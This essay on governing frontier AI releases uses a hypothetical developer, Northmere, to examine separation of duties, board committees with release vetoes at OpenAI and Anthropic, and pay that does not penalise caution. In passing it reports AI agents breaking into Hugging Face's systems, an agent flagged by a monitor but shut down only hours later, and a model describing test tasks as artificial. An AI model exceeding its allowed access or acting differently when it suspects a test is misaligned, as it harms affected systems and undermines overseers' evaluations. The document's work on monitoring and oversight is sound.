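Northmere can also measure whether its reviewers are independent. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws in agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the people. Airport security tests screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of fake weapons onto their X-ray displays. Suppose Northmere plants 200 flaws, and the AI reviewer and the human reviewer each miss 40. If they judge independently, they should both miss about eight of the same flaws. If the human copies the AI's judgment half the time, they should both miss about 24. Reviewers who suspect a test may try harder, so the overlap is probably larger in ordinary work. Companies have tested their AI monitors this way, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the human reviewers.

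Human review can also be too slow. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but staff took another two and a half hours to shut the run down. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people kept reading 50 a week, clearing them would take almost two years. Staff would surely work faster in an emergency, but the reviewer on duty still needs the power to stop an agent without a second person's agreement.

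Pistillo and colleagues work at Apollo Research, which tests models for these companies and would probably gain work if governments adopted the proposals. However, most of the figures come from the companies themselves, and nobody outside the companies can check whether the figures are typical.

### Delay, blurred responsibility and reviewers who know too little

The best evidence that outside approval wastes time comes from software. For *Accelerate* (2018), Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim surveyed thousands of software professionals. Teams that needed approval from a manager or an outside board released changes more slowly and took longer to recover from failures, and their changes failed just as often as other teams' did. Teams whose members reviewed one another's code did better.

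The finding concerns ordinary software, where a fault usually shows up quickly and engineers can reverse the change. It is a good reason not to send every bug fix to the head of testing. It applies much less to a new model, whose worst failures may be rare, slow to appear or impossible to undo. At Northmere, two days of a tester's time on each of the 100 smaller releases would take 200 days a year, about one full-time employee's work. The delay to customers is a bigger drawback, but testers can shorten it by working alongside the builders instead of waiting for a finished model.

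Extra approvers can also make it less clear who is responsible, as Davies and Zhivitskaya's remark suggests. If Marsh thinks that testing will catch any problem, and the testers think that Marsh will weigh up the risks, both may be less careful. Each signature should therefore cover a different claim, so that neither signer can later say the other was responsible for it. The head of testing signs that the planned tests ran on this exact model and that the results give no grounds for objection. Marsh signs that the remaining risk is acceptable.

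The hardest objection to separation is that it keeps reviewers away from the knowledge they need, since the people who best understand a new model are usually the ones who built it. Northmere could assign researchers to testing for a year and let testers attend the meetings where research plans its training runs. By Tirole's argument, a researcher who will soon return to a former manager has a reason to judge that manager's model leniently, so they should test somebody else's. The researcher who ran the permission test had come from research. She read the model's written reasoning and noticed that it described some of the tasks as artificial, whereas a compliance officer with a list of pass marks might only have counted the failures.

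## Giving a board committee the power to stop a release

Everyone who reviews a release at Northmere works for Helen Marsh, who sets the testing team's budget and its head's pay. Separating duties works fairly well for disputes inside the company, such as the one over six failures in 400, but it helps much less when all of management wants to launch, as it may well after a rival's release.

Directors don't work for the chief executive, so a board committee with a veto can stop a release even when every manager, including the head of testing, has come to support it. But most directors have other jobs, meet a few times a year and know far less about a model than the people who want to release it. The voluntary accord that leading developers reached with the White House in September 2026 calls for board committees, so several companies now face the practical question of how to set one up.

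### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, a boss and a subordinate must choose among projects, and each can put effort into finding out which are good. If the boss learns the facts, she picks the project she prefers. If she doesn't, picking at random would risk disaster, so she approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, provided their interests overlap enough to make the proposal better than choosing no project.

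If the boss learns the facts with probability E and the subordinate with probability e, the boss's own choice prevails with probability E and the subordinate's with probability (1 − E) × e. Suppose a board has the full legal right to decide every case but finds out the facts for itself one time in ten, while its managers know them nine times in ten. The board then decides 10% of the time and the managers decide 81% of the time. In the other 9% of cases, nobody knows enough to act.

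The same arithmetic applies to a veto. Suppose that four of Northmere's 40 major releases over five years are unsafe, that management proposes all 40, and that the committee approves anything it has no specific reason to refuse. If two committees have the same formal powers, but one learns the facts for itself on a quarter of releases and the other on three quarters, the first will stop an average of one unsafe model and the second will stop three.

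Aghion and Tirole also found that subordinates put less effort into finding out the facts when they expect a well-informed boss to overrule them, because their own choice is less likely to prevail. If Northmere's committee reran every test, the testers might do theirs less carefully. Rerunning a few tests chosen at random should discourage them less.

In the model, an uninformed boss approves a proposal because it is, on average, worth having. Northmere can reverse that default for releases that could do severe harm by requiring the committee to refuse until it has the evidence. Managers would then have to inform the committee to get such a release approved. They would still choose what to send, so the committee also needs its own way to gather information.

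### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In 2023, OpenAI's board had about as much formal authority as a board can have. It ran a nonprofit that controlled the business, its independent directors held no equity, and investors could neither elect nor remove them. On 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board.

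Within three days, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it although he had voted for the dismissal. Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power, offered to hire the employees. The dismissal endangered a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. By 22 November Altman had a deal to return, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

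The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they also needed the staff to keep working and Microsoft to keep supplying the company, and they had given both very little explanation. They had also been short of information for a long time. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had several times given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Bret Taylor, who became chairman after Altman's return, said he was disappointed that she was revisiting the matter and pointed to the outside law firm's review.

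Dismissing a chief executive is a poor way to stop a release. It puts all employees' jobs and shares at risk at once, which gives them a reason to unite against the board, whereas a three-week delay makes the product team miss a launch date. A veto over releases is a smaller power, so directors are more likely to use it, and they can use it often enough for people to get used to it. The veto still depends on the power of dismissal, which is the board's last resort against a chief executive who ignores a veto.

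### What a committee needs

Corporate audit committees offer the best precedent. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, had an audit committee chaired by an accounting professor and former dean of Stanford's business school. The committee relied on what managers told it and on an outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, that earned more in 2000 from consulting for Enron than from auditing it. US Senate investigators also found that financial ties to the company had compromised some directors' independence.

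Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a listed company's audit committee hires and pays the outside auditor itself. The committee can also hire its own lawyers and advisers at the company's expense. Its members may not accept consulting or advisory fees from the company. No comparable American rule covers a committee that reviews AI models, so a developer has to set these conditions itself.

Money and advisers are not enough if members think refusing a profitable launch is outside their job. In practice, the business judgment rule protects careful refusals as well as careful approvals, so directors run little legal risk by saying no. They may still feel that shareholders appointed them to make money. A charter can settle this in advance by requiring them to leave revenue out of safety decisions.

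Timing matters as much as access. Directors who receive a 200-page file two days before a launch can approve the launch or cause a crisis, and most will approve. If they see the test plan when the head of testing signs it, they can ask for a better test while there is still time to run one.

Finding members with no stake in the launch is harder, because many of the people who understand frontier models own shares in AI companies or run businesses that buy from them. Members also need protection from removal. A board that creates a committee by ordinary resolution can usually abolish it the same way, and could do so right after the committee refuses a release.

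### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

In May 2024, OpenAI formed a Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Its first four members were Altman, Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. Fortune (2024) pointed out that Altman had dismantled the Superalignment team weeks earlier. OpenAI still listed him as a member when Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, joined the committee in August.

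The committee became more independent that September, when Altman left it and Kolter became chair. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had joined in June, stayed on with D'Angelo and Seligman. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), company leaders would brief the committee on safety tests for major releases. The committee and the full board could together delay a launch until safety concerns were addressed.

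The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, on conditions that included keeping these powers. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee belongs to the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the committee's chair may not be a director of the company. The committee can require safeguards or halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security, committee members and the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' profits.

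That duty allows directors to refuse a release but does not require them to. A director could sincerely argue that a quick launch serves the mission because it pays for safety research or keeps a less careful rival from leading. The committee's explicit power to halt concerns releases, and whether it can stop OpenAI's staff from using a model internally depends on a separate contract. That contract gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI had to give the contract to California but has not published it.

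The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists parallel commitments. Critics who had fought the restructuring wrote in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the result was still contrary to the charitable mission but much better than OpenAI's first plan.

Kolter said that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. Citing confidentiality, he declined to say whether it had ever held back a model (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*). Six months later, on 12 May 2026, he testified in the lawsuit that Musk lost for suing too late. He said that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of models, and that many other times its requests for information or more data before a final review had ended up delaying a release. He said that nobody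 had resisted.

Kolter's court testimony is the best public evidence that a board committee at a frontier developer has changed release decisions. But he didn't name the models or say how long the delays lasted, and requests that nobody resisted don't show what would happen if Altman badly wanted to launch. The informal delays may be the better sign, because a committee that asks for missing data is gaining the knowledge it needs to have real authority.

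Not For Private Gain, a September 2026 report by the advocacy groups Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode, raises doubts about the committee's oversight of the company. Every director of the foundation except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The committee's members work part time, and the groups found no public evidence that the foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The foundation had made its first full-time hires only that March, mainly for grants and general operations. The groups also could not tell whether anyone had warned the committee about earlier security failures before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July.

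They also counted six of the foundation's ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. One of the six, D'Angelo, sits on the committee and runs Quora, whose Poe chatbot service is a major OpenAI customer. A commercial tie doesn't prove that a director would vote badly, and D'Angelo was among the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023. But Sarbanes-Oxley's ban on fees also applies without proof of bad judgment.

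The foundation is partly responsible for its own lack of staff. Under the California agreement, the company must lend it the people and technology it reasonably needs, without charge, and the foundation's board makes the final decision if the two disagree. The directors could therefore request engineers at any time, but almost all of them also sit on the company's board.

Kolter's right to information is similarly limited. He may attend the company's board meetings and receives whatever that board receives, including anything extra on safety. This right doesn't give him information about a test that managers haven't reported to the company's directors. Even California, which has subpoena powers, has complained of difficulty getting information from OpenAI. It sued the foundation and the company over the Hugging Face attack in November 2026, and the California Attorney General's *Complaint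 for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of refusing investigators detailed information about its incidents. OpenAI replied that it had engaged constructively with the state, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

OpenAI did meet one of the critics' demands. The agreements gave it until late October 2026 to have a second director who served only on the foundation's board. On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and now advises the US government's centre for testing AI models. He joined the committee and is a non-voting observer on the company's board. In his government job, he takes no part in matters concerning OpenAI or in model evaluations. *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard by critics, called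 the appointment the bare minimum because nine of the foundation's 11 directors still serve on both boards.

Christiano's appointment matters more to the committee than to the foundation's full board. If the committee's other members are unchanged, two of its five members now sit only on the foundation's board, and both specialize in AI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and asked the world to judge developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

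OpenAI maintains that its governance works. In November 2026 it described the committee as overseeing the company's safety determinations, and the foundation says its governance is stronger with people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions. The public can't check whether the governance works without knowing how often the committee has refused a release, what it saw beforehand and how many people work for it. OpenAI could publish all three without revealing anything about an unreleased model.

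Protection from removal is the least settled condition. Altman cannot dismiss Kolter, but the foundation's board decides what powers the committee has, and it only has to notify California before making a material change. OpenAI is also planning to sell shares to the public, possibly in 2027. The advocacy groups want OpenAI to confirm that the committee's contract and the foundation's power to appoint the company's directors will remain in force after the sale.

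### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Christiano was one of the first trustees of a different arrangement, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company announced in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. A special class of shares lets them elect some of Anthropic's directors, and the company designed that proportion to grow into a majority. By April 2026, directors chosen by the Trust made up most of the board.

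The Trust has little direct power over a particular release. It can effectively veto a risk assessment, but only if the assessment relies on the danger of rivals' models. In April, Anthropic (2026) also allowed the Trust to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports, gave it approval over the reviewers and promised it regular briefings. These changes give the Trust better information, but most releases still happen between reports.

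Anthropic's scaling policy gives the company's trustees no general power to halt a launch. If the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer both approved a launch that worried the trustees, the trustees could raise the matter with the directors and in time replace some of them, but the model could be in use for weeks before a new director took a seat.

In 2024, critics of the Trust complained that it had chosen only one director when, by their count, it could already have chosen three of five. They also pointed out that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, and that Anthropic had not disclosed how large. Brian Israel, then the company's general counsel, said that directors elected by the Trust owed shareholders the same duties as other directors, and he was confident that nothing like OpenAI's board crisis of November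 2023 could happen at Anthropic.

A public benefit corporation's directors could refuse a release after a careful process with little to fear from the courts, so some critics went too far in concluding that the Trust could not act as a check. The complaint about unused appointments also no longer holds, because the Trust's choices are now a majority of the board. The Trust would still find it hard to act in time. OpenAI's committee can stop a launch in time, but most of its members also sit on the company's board. Anthropic's trustees are better insulated from the company's finances but less closely involved in its decisions.

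OpenAI and Anthropic both need enormous amounts of money. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) compared them with Alphabet, Google's parent, and concluded that all three ultimately resolve conflicts between mission and money in favour of money. She notes that Anthropic reported an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Her conclusion is too sweeping, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both accepted delays of a few weeks. Neither has yet had to give up a major product for good, though.

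### When a founder controls the votes

Mark Zuckerberg owns roughly 13% of Meta's shares but controls about 61% of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. He can elect the whole board without any other shareholder's support. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half of its votes. Zuckerberg, or Page and Brin acting together, could therefore take away a board committee's power to stop a release, even if the committee had a large staff and members with no stake in the launch.

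Meta has accepted some outside control over its content moderation. Since 2020 its Oversight Board, whose members are not Meta employees, has made binding decisions on whether particular posts stay up. Meta funds the board through a separate trust. But the board's advice on general policy is not binding. In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosen its rules on hate speech. The Oversight Board later criticised the company for making the changes hastily and outside its usual procedure. A release committee might similarly be able to refuse one model while the founder rewrote the rules for the next.

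Founder control can also make it easier for a cautious founder to delay a release. Zuckerberg could hold back a model for a year without investors dismissing him, which few chief executives could do. But the public then depends on one person's judgment, even when that person most wants to launch.

A founder who wants the committee to survive even if they later change their mind can write its powers into the company's charter and require a separate vote of the other shareholders to amend them. OpenAI and Anthropic go further by giving special shares to a body that investors do not elect. Founders rarely do either voluntarily, so a regulator or large customer judging a founder-controlled company should ask who could abolish the committee and how quickly.

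### Northmere's committee

Northmere's board committee can stop a major release at any time before launch, but nobody has yet worked out how its members would know when to do so.

| Condition | Northmere's rule | How the board checks it |
|---|---|---|
| A duty that permits refusal | Under the charter, members consider only whether a release is safe enough, and leave revenue out | Candidates describe a profitable release they would refuse |
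| Timely information | The committee's staff get the test plan when the head of testing signs it, and raw results as they arrive. Without a complete file five days before launch, the launch waits | Compare the dates of test results with the dates staff received them |
| Its own staff | Two engineers and a lawyer, hired by the committee, with a reserved share of computing power | Staff repeat one test each quarter, chosen at random |
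| No stake in the launch | Three members on fixed fees, with no shares or options and no jobs at customers, suppliers or rivals | Yearly declarations, which the company publishes |
| Protection from removal | Three-year terms. Ending one early, or changing the committee's powers, takes a vote of shareholders who are not executives | A lawyer outside the company tries to find a way round the rule |

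On 8 May, Marsh decided to release the chat product and hold back the agent until the larger permission test ended on the 25th. The rules would have mattered if events had then gone slightly differently. Two big customers might have threatened to leave, and under that pressure Marsh might have decided on 11 May to release the agent too, and the head of testing might have withdrawn the objection.

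No manager now opposes the launch. But the committee's engineers have had the 400 test transcripts since 4 May and have read the six failures, so they can see that the decision changed without new evidence. The committee can refuse the agent without proving that it is dangerous, and does so until the larger test is finished. This delays Northmere by 11 days and may lose it two customers.

If the committee had first heard of the matter on 13 May, from a summary that Marsh's office wrote, its members would have read that the testing team had no objection. They would almost certainly have allowed the agent's release.

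Each committee member will spend two days on each of eight major releases, or 16 days a year on top of ordinary board meetings, so Northmere will have to pay for the time and turn away candidates who already sit on several boards. Reviewing the 100 smaller releases as well would overwhelm the committee, but its staff see the list of them and can call in for review any that looks misclassified.

A committee with no stake in revenue may also refuse releases too readily, since its members would share the blame for a disaster and gain nothing from a good product. Northmere therefore requires the committee to state in writing what evidence would lift each refusal, and a refusal lapses after 30 days unless the committee renews it with reasons. Marsh can respond to those reasons but cannot overrule the committee. The committee has never refused a release, so it has scheduled a rehearsal for June.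 It will block a mock release on the morning of launch and check whether the servers stay offline.

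## Designing pay and promotion so that caution is not penalised

The three members of Northmere's board committee receive fixed fees and own no shares in the company. Nearly everyone else with a say in the agent's release stands to gain from it. The head of product earns a bonus when major releases ship on time, and the head of testing owns shares that rise after a good launch. The researcher who ran the permission test comes up for promotion in the autumn, and the head of product sits on the panel.

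Pay can bias a release decision without anybody breaking a rule, because much of the decision is judgment, including whether an ambiguous transcript counts as a failure. In a 1995 experiment by Linda Babcock and colleagues, pairs of people negotiated a settlement over the same road accident, using the same case file. When the negotiators knew which side they were on before reading the file, 28% of pairs failed to agree, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards. Knowing their side seems to have changed how they read the evidence. Northmere can easily apply the same design by giving unclear transcripts to a tester on another project who doesn't know which model produced them or when it is due to launch.

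Some of the pressure to release models comes from how developers make money. Anthropic told prospective investors that new models drive usage and revenue, and that staying competitive takes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Employees who own shares can work out how a delay would affect their wealth.

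### Rewarding what is easy to count

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies workers who divide their attention between several tasks when their employer can measure only some of them. In one example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores neglects curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not measure. At an AI developer, it is easy to measure whether a model went on sale by the planned date, but much harder to measure how well it was checked, since a thorough check and a lazy one often both find no faults.

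Let α be the reward for each hour's worth of measured shipping work, paid on top of a fixed salary. Checking earns nothing extra, though people do some of it out of professional pride. An extra hour of shipping work is worth B₁ to the company, an extra hour of checking is worth B₂, and each extra hour of shipping takes k hours away from checking. If the measure is accurate, the best reward is:

α = B₁ − k × B₂

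Suppose an hour of shipping is worth $100 to the company and an hour of checking is worth $150. If each hour of shipping displaces half an hour of checking, the best reward for shipping is $25 an hour. If it displaces 48 minutes, the best reward is minus $20, so the company would do better to penalise shipping. If the measure of shipping is noisy and employees dislike uncertain pay, the best reward is closer to zero.

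In the extreme case, people care only about their total effort and put each hour wherever it pays most, so any reward for shipping draws all of their attention away from checking. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that if the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract is then a fixed salary, even when the employer could measure and reward the other task. METR followed similar reasoning in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). It paid developers $150 an hour because a bonus for each finished issue might have led them to split issues up or lower their standards.

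The model also supports separating duties. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer should give easily measured tasks to one person, with strong rewards, and harder-to-measure tasks to someone on flatter pay. Northmere can do this with its testers, but it can't take all the checking away from the head of product, who owns the risks of what the product team builds. The head of product's shipping bonus should therefore be small too. The theory omits much, including reputation and the wish not to hurt anyone, but a US bank ran something close to a test of it. Sumit Agarwal and Itzhak Ben-David found that when the bank moved some small-business loan officers from a salary to pay by volume, those officers made more and larger loans, and defaults rose by more than a quarter.

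### What a delay costs the head of product

Suppose the head of product holds $4 million of Northmere shares, and a four-week delay would cut their value by 2%, or $80,000. The delay would also remove a 0.5% chance of an accident that halves the share price. Removing that risk is worth $10,000 to the head of product, which is 0.5% of a $2 million loss. If the accident would do $10 billion of harm, removing the risk is worth $50 million to the public.

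Other shareholders would also lose 2%, which is $1 billion at a company worth $50 billion. But much of that would be business moving to a rival, so the public would lose little. The head of product's $80,000 loss is therefore a poor guide to whether the delay is worthwhile.

A company can respond by deferring part of an executive's pay and cancelling it after an accident. Putting $2 million at risk in this way adds only another $10,000 to the value of waiting. More generally, someone who counts only their own money prefers the delay when the chance of an accident exceeds

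p = dE ÷ (hE + D)

where E is their equity, d the share of it that a delay costs, h the share that an accident costs, and D the deferred pay they would lose.

| Arrangement for the head of product | Cost of the delay | Loss in an accident | Prefers delay if the chance of an accident exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4m of shares | $80,000 | $2m | 4% |
| $4m of shares, $2m of deferred pay at risk | $80,000 | $4m | 2% |
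| $2m of shares | $40,000 | $1m | 4% |
| $2m of shares, $2m of deferred pay at risk | $40,000 | $3m | 1.3% |
| $4m of shares, $2m of deferred pay at risk, company makes good three quarters of the delay's cost | $20,000 | $4m | 0.5% |

Halving the shares does not change the threshold by itself, because it halves both what the person loses by waiting and what they lose in an accident. It does make the money matter less relative to everything else the person cares about. Threatening a larger loss is an expensive way to lower the threshold. Northmere would need to put $14 million at risk to bring it down to 0.5% with deferred pay alone. With $2 million at risk, it could reach the same threshold by reimbursing $60,000 of what the delay costs the person.

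No penalty on an individual could match the harm. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) proposes contracts for employees who approve AI agents' work. It sets the fine for approving a defect at the damage divided by the chance of detection. For a $10 billion harm that was certain to be detected, the fine would be $10 billion, 5,000 times the head of product's deferred pay.

### Deferral and clawback at banks

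Banks have the longest experience of holding pay at risk. After the 2007–2008 crisis, regulators concluded that bankers had collected bonuses on loans that later failed. British rules came to require the most senior bank managers to wait up to seven years for part of their bonus, and banks to be ready to take back bonuses already paid (clawback) for at least seven years. In October 2025 the regulators cut the senior managers' wait to four years.

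Shawn Cole, Martin Kanz and Leora Klapper (2015) tested bonus designs on 209 Indian loan officers, who judged real past applications whose outcomes the researchers already knew. Officers who earned money for approving good loans and lost it for approving bad ones screened more carefully and made more profitable choices than officers paid by volume. Paying the same reward three months later weakened the effect, so deferral is worthwhile only if evidence of bad decisions is likely to emerge during the delay.

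Evidence from the financial crisis is mixed. Rosalind Bennett, Levent Güntay and Haluk Unal (2015) compared about 370 US bank holding companies and found that those whose chief executives held more of their wealth in pensions and deferred pay, relative to shares, in 2006 were less likely to default and performed better in the crisis. Cautious banks may simply have chosen such contracts. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz (2011) found that banks whose chief executives had interests closely aligned with shareholders' did no better, and possibly worse. Those executives lost more than $30 million each on average, so owning many shares evidently did not make them careful.

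Clawback has worked as a punishment. Wells Fargo set its branch staff aggressive sales targets, and they opened as many as 3.5 million accounts that customers may not have authorised. In 2016 and 2017 the board cancelled or recovered about $69 million from the former chief executive, John Stumpf, and $67 million from the head of the retail bank, Carrie Tolstedt. The board acted only after regulators had fined the bank and Congress had questioned Stumpf, although a newspaper had exposed the practice in 2013.

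AI accidents may be too rare, or happen too late, for a clawback triggered only by an accident to work. Northmere's $2 million would deter more if the company cancelled it for conduct that an auditor can find, such as hiding a test result or launching without the required signatures. If auditors catch half of such breaches, the expected penalty is $1 million, more than 12 times what the head of product would gain by avoiding the delay. The grounds for cancellation need to be narrow and written in advance, because a company can misuse its power over people's pay. OpenAI's exit agreements, for example, threatened the equity of departing employees who criticised the company.

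A rival can also undo the effect of deferring a bonus by compensating a recruit for what they forfeit by leaving. British regulators responded by requiring that bonuses bought out this way could still be cancelled. AI developers compete for staff at least as fiercely as banks do, but no such rule covers them.

### Microsoft's security bonus

In 2023 hackers linked to China broke into Microsoft's cloud email service and read the messages of senior US officials. A government review board concluded in April 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Two months later Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Congress that a third of the individual-performance part of senior executives' bonuses would depend on cybersecurity. Microsoft also made security part of every employee's performance review.

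Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked the board to reduce his cash bonus for that year, and he received about $5 million, roughly half of what he would otherwise have got. His total pay still rose by more than 60%, to about $79 million, because most of it came in shares. Microsoft's change shows that a large company can add a safety-related measure to bonuses within months of a scandal. Outsiders cannot tell whether it prevented any intrusions. It also covers security, not whether an AI model is fit to release.

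### What AI developers disclose

Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing gives the fullest account of pay at a frontier developer. Dario Amodei received about $18 million in 2025, of which $654,167 was salary and about $13.3 million was shares and options, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). The share awards vest over time, and only once the registration for the listing takes effect. Private companies often use this condition for tax reasons, but it also gives executives a personal reason to avoid anything that might delay the listing. Anthropic wants the awards to align executives with long-term shareholder value, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options* (2026), and none of the reported conditions concerns safety.

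Anthropic can recover pay after a financial restatement. US listing rules already require this, but only for pay that depends on financial results, so the legal minimum would not cover shares that vest with time. A ban on hedging is more useful here, since an executive who had insured their shares against a fall would lose less after an accident.

Financial Express reported that independent directors will receive $100,000 a year in cash and $325,000 in shares, so about three quarters of their basic pay will depend on the share price. The chair of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust receives a fixed fee instead.

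Other developers have disclosed less about pay that could affect release decisions. Sam Altman held no equity in OpenAI when it restructured in October 2025, which removes one motive for him to rush releases, though most of his staff do hold equity. Alphabet and Meta publish their top executives' pay because they are listed companies. No frontier developer appears to have published a rule that ties bonuses, share awards or performance reviews to the safety of its model releases. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX have not disclosed whether their safety reviewers earn anything extra when a model ships on time.

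The EU's Code of Practice asks developers to promote a healthy risk culture, for example by discouraging excessive risk-taking with incentives and enough independence for the staff who assess systemic risks. A regulator could ask a signatory to show how it sets those employees' pay, but the Code does not require developers to publish this information.

### Paying the people who check

The simplest change is to stop paying reviewers for launches. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the pay and promotion of the person who challenges a decision not to depend on its approval. Northmere's testers therefore get no bonus for a release, and the board committee sets the head of testing's pay without advice from product or research. British regulators similarly require banks to pay risk and compliance staff independently of the business those staff oversee.

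A salary alone gives a reviewer little reason to check carefully when the work is dull. Northmere could pay a bonus for each fault found, but this is a weak incentive when faults are rare. Suppose a reviewer earns $5,000 for finding a serious fault, there is one to find in 1 of every 100 checks, and a thorough check is 50 percentage points more likely than a quick one to find it. Being thorough then earns the reviewer an average of $25 more per check.

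*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) analyses this problem for people who check AI output, whose reward for effort shrinks as the AI improves. It proposes planting errors at a known rate, so that the reward no longer depends on how often the AI fails. If Northmere plants a fault in one check in five, thoroughness is worth another $500. Northmere already plants flaws to test whether its reviewers are independent, so the extra cost is mostly the prizes. A second tester grades each reported fault before Northmere pays, so that people can't claim prizes for trivial faults such as typing errors.

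Promotion probably matters more than any of these sums. *Performance Incentives with Multiple Instruments* (Madsen, Williams and Skrzypacz, 2025) compares bonuses with prizes such as promotion. In its model, the best scheme withholds prizes after failure and gives extra ones after success, sometimes with money as well. Many careers work roughly this way, which does harm if a company counts a delayed launch as a failure. Northmere takes the head of product off the researcher's promotion panel and fills it with people who have no part in the launch. They read three of her test reports and ask whether another tester could repeat the work and whether she stated the uncertainty fairly. They don't consider whether the model shipped on time.

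### Paying someone to argue one side

An impartial investigator may be a poor choice for finding evidence. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, explained why organisations often do better with two people who each argue for one side, as a court does with a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. The argument, as Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) put it in *Sequential Advocacy*, is that evidence is often too hard to specify in a contract, so the employer can reward people only according to its final decision.

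Suppose Northmere will choose a limited release if it has no strong evidence, or if strong evidence on each side cancels out. A search for strong evidence in favour of full release succeeds half the time, as does a search for strong evidence in favour of withholding the model. Each search takes $10,000 worth of effort. A single investigator who earns a reward only if the decision moves away from the limited release has a 50% chance of earning it after one search. The chance is still 50% after both searches, because the decision moves only if the investigator finds evidence on exactly one side. The investigator therefore has no financial reason to do the second search. Rewarding the limited release as well would not help, since the investigator could then earn money without searching at all.

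With two advocates, each wins only by finding evidence when the other finds none, which happens a quarter of the time. A $40,000 prize therefore exactly repays the $10,000 of effort on average, and an advocate who doesn't search never wins. Northmere pays an average of $20,000 for both searches.

Beniers and colleagues found that an employer can pay less if the advocates search in turn. When both search at once over a longer period, one side's early success leaves the other with less to gain from continuing, and the employer has to overpay to keep both at work. If they search in turn, the employer can set the later reward after seeing the earlier evidence. However, this makes the decision slower or produces less information in the same time. With ten days to a launch, Northmere should ask product for its written case early and leave most of the time for the reply.

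Advocates may hide evidence that hurts their side, but Beniers and colleagues use a model that rules this out by assumption. In *Opinions as Incentives*, Che and Kartik (2009) found that, even without any prize for winning, an adviser whose opinion differs more from the decision-maker's has more reason to search for evidence but reveals less of what turns up. According to *Partisan Advocates*, partisans also cost less to hire than impartial agents. A company therefore has some reason to pick a reviewer who already doubts the AI model, provided that everyone can see the raw logs.

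Northmere can pay for failures instead of refusals, because a failure that another tester can reproduce is firm enough evidence to write into a contract. For each major release, it appoints a challenger from outside the launch, who spends two weeks building the case against it. The challenger gets a fixed fee and a reward for each serious failure that someone else reproduces. This addresses much of the worry that people paid to find faults will block too much, because the challenger has no veto and earns the same whether Marsh releases the model, delays it or adds a safeguard. The head of testing, who does have a veto, receives no reward for faults and stays neutral.

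### When a safety target misses the disaster

Executives who earn a bonus for good safety figures will focus on those figures, which can look good even after a disaster. In April 2010 Transocean's drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico and killed 11 people, nine of them Transocean employees. The company told shareholders the next year that it had achieved "an exemplary statistical safety record" in 2010, and its executives collected part of their safety bonus. The bonus formula used the rate and potential severity of incidents across the whole fleet, so one catastrophe barely changed the result. After a public outcry, the executives gave their safety bonuses to a fund for the victims' families.

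An AI developer could easily repeat this by rewarding a fall in flagged incidents, which engineers could achieve by loosening the monitor or classing more incidents as minor. Northmere instead rewards actions that another person can verify and that are hard to do badly on purpose, such as finishing every planned test before announcing the launch date to customers, or reporting a near miss within a day. It also lets the board committee use its own judgment to reduce a bonus, provided it does so in writing. This discretion could allow favouritism, but that is a smaller danger than a formula that pays bonuses in the year of a disaster.

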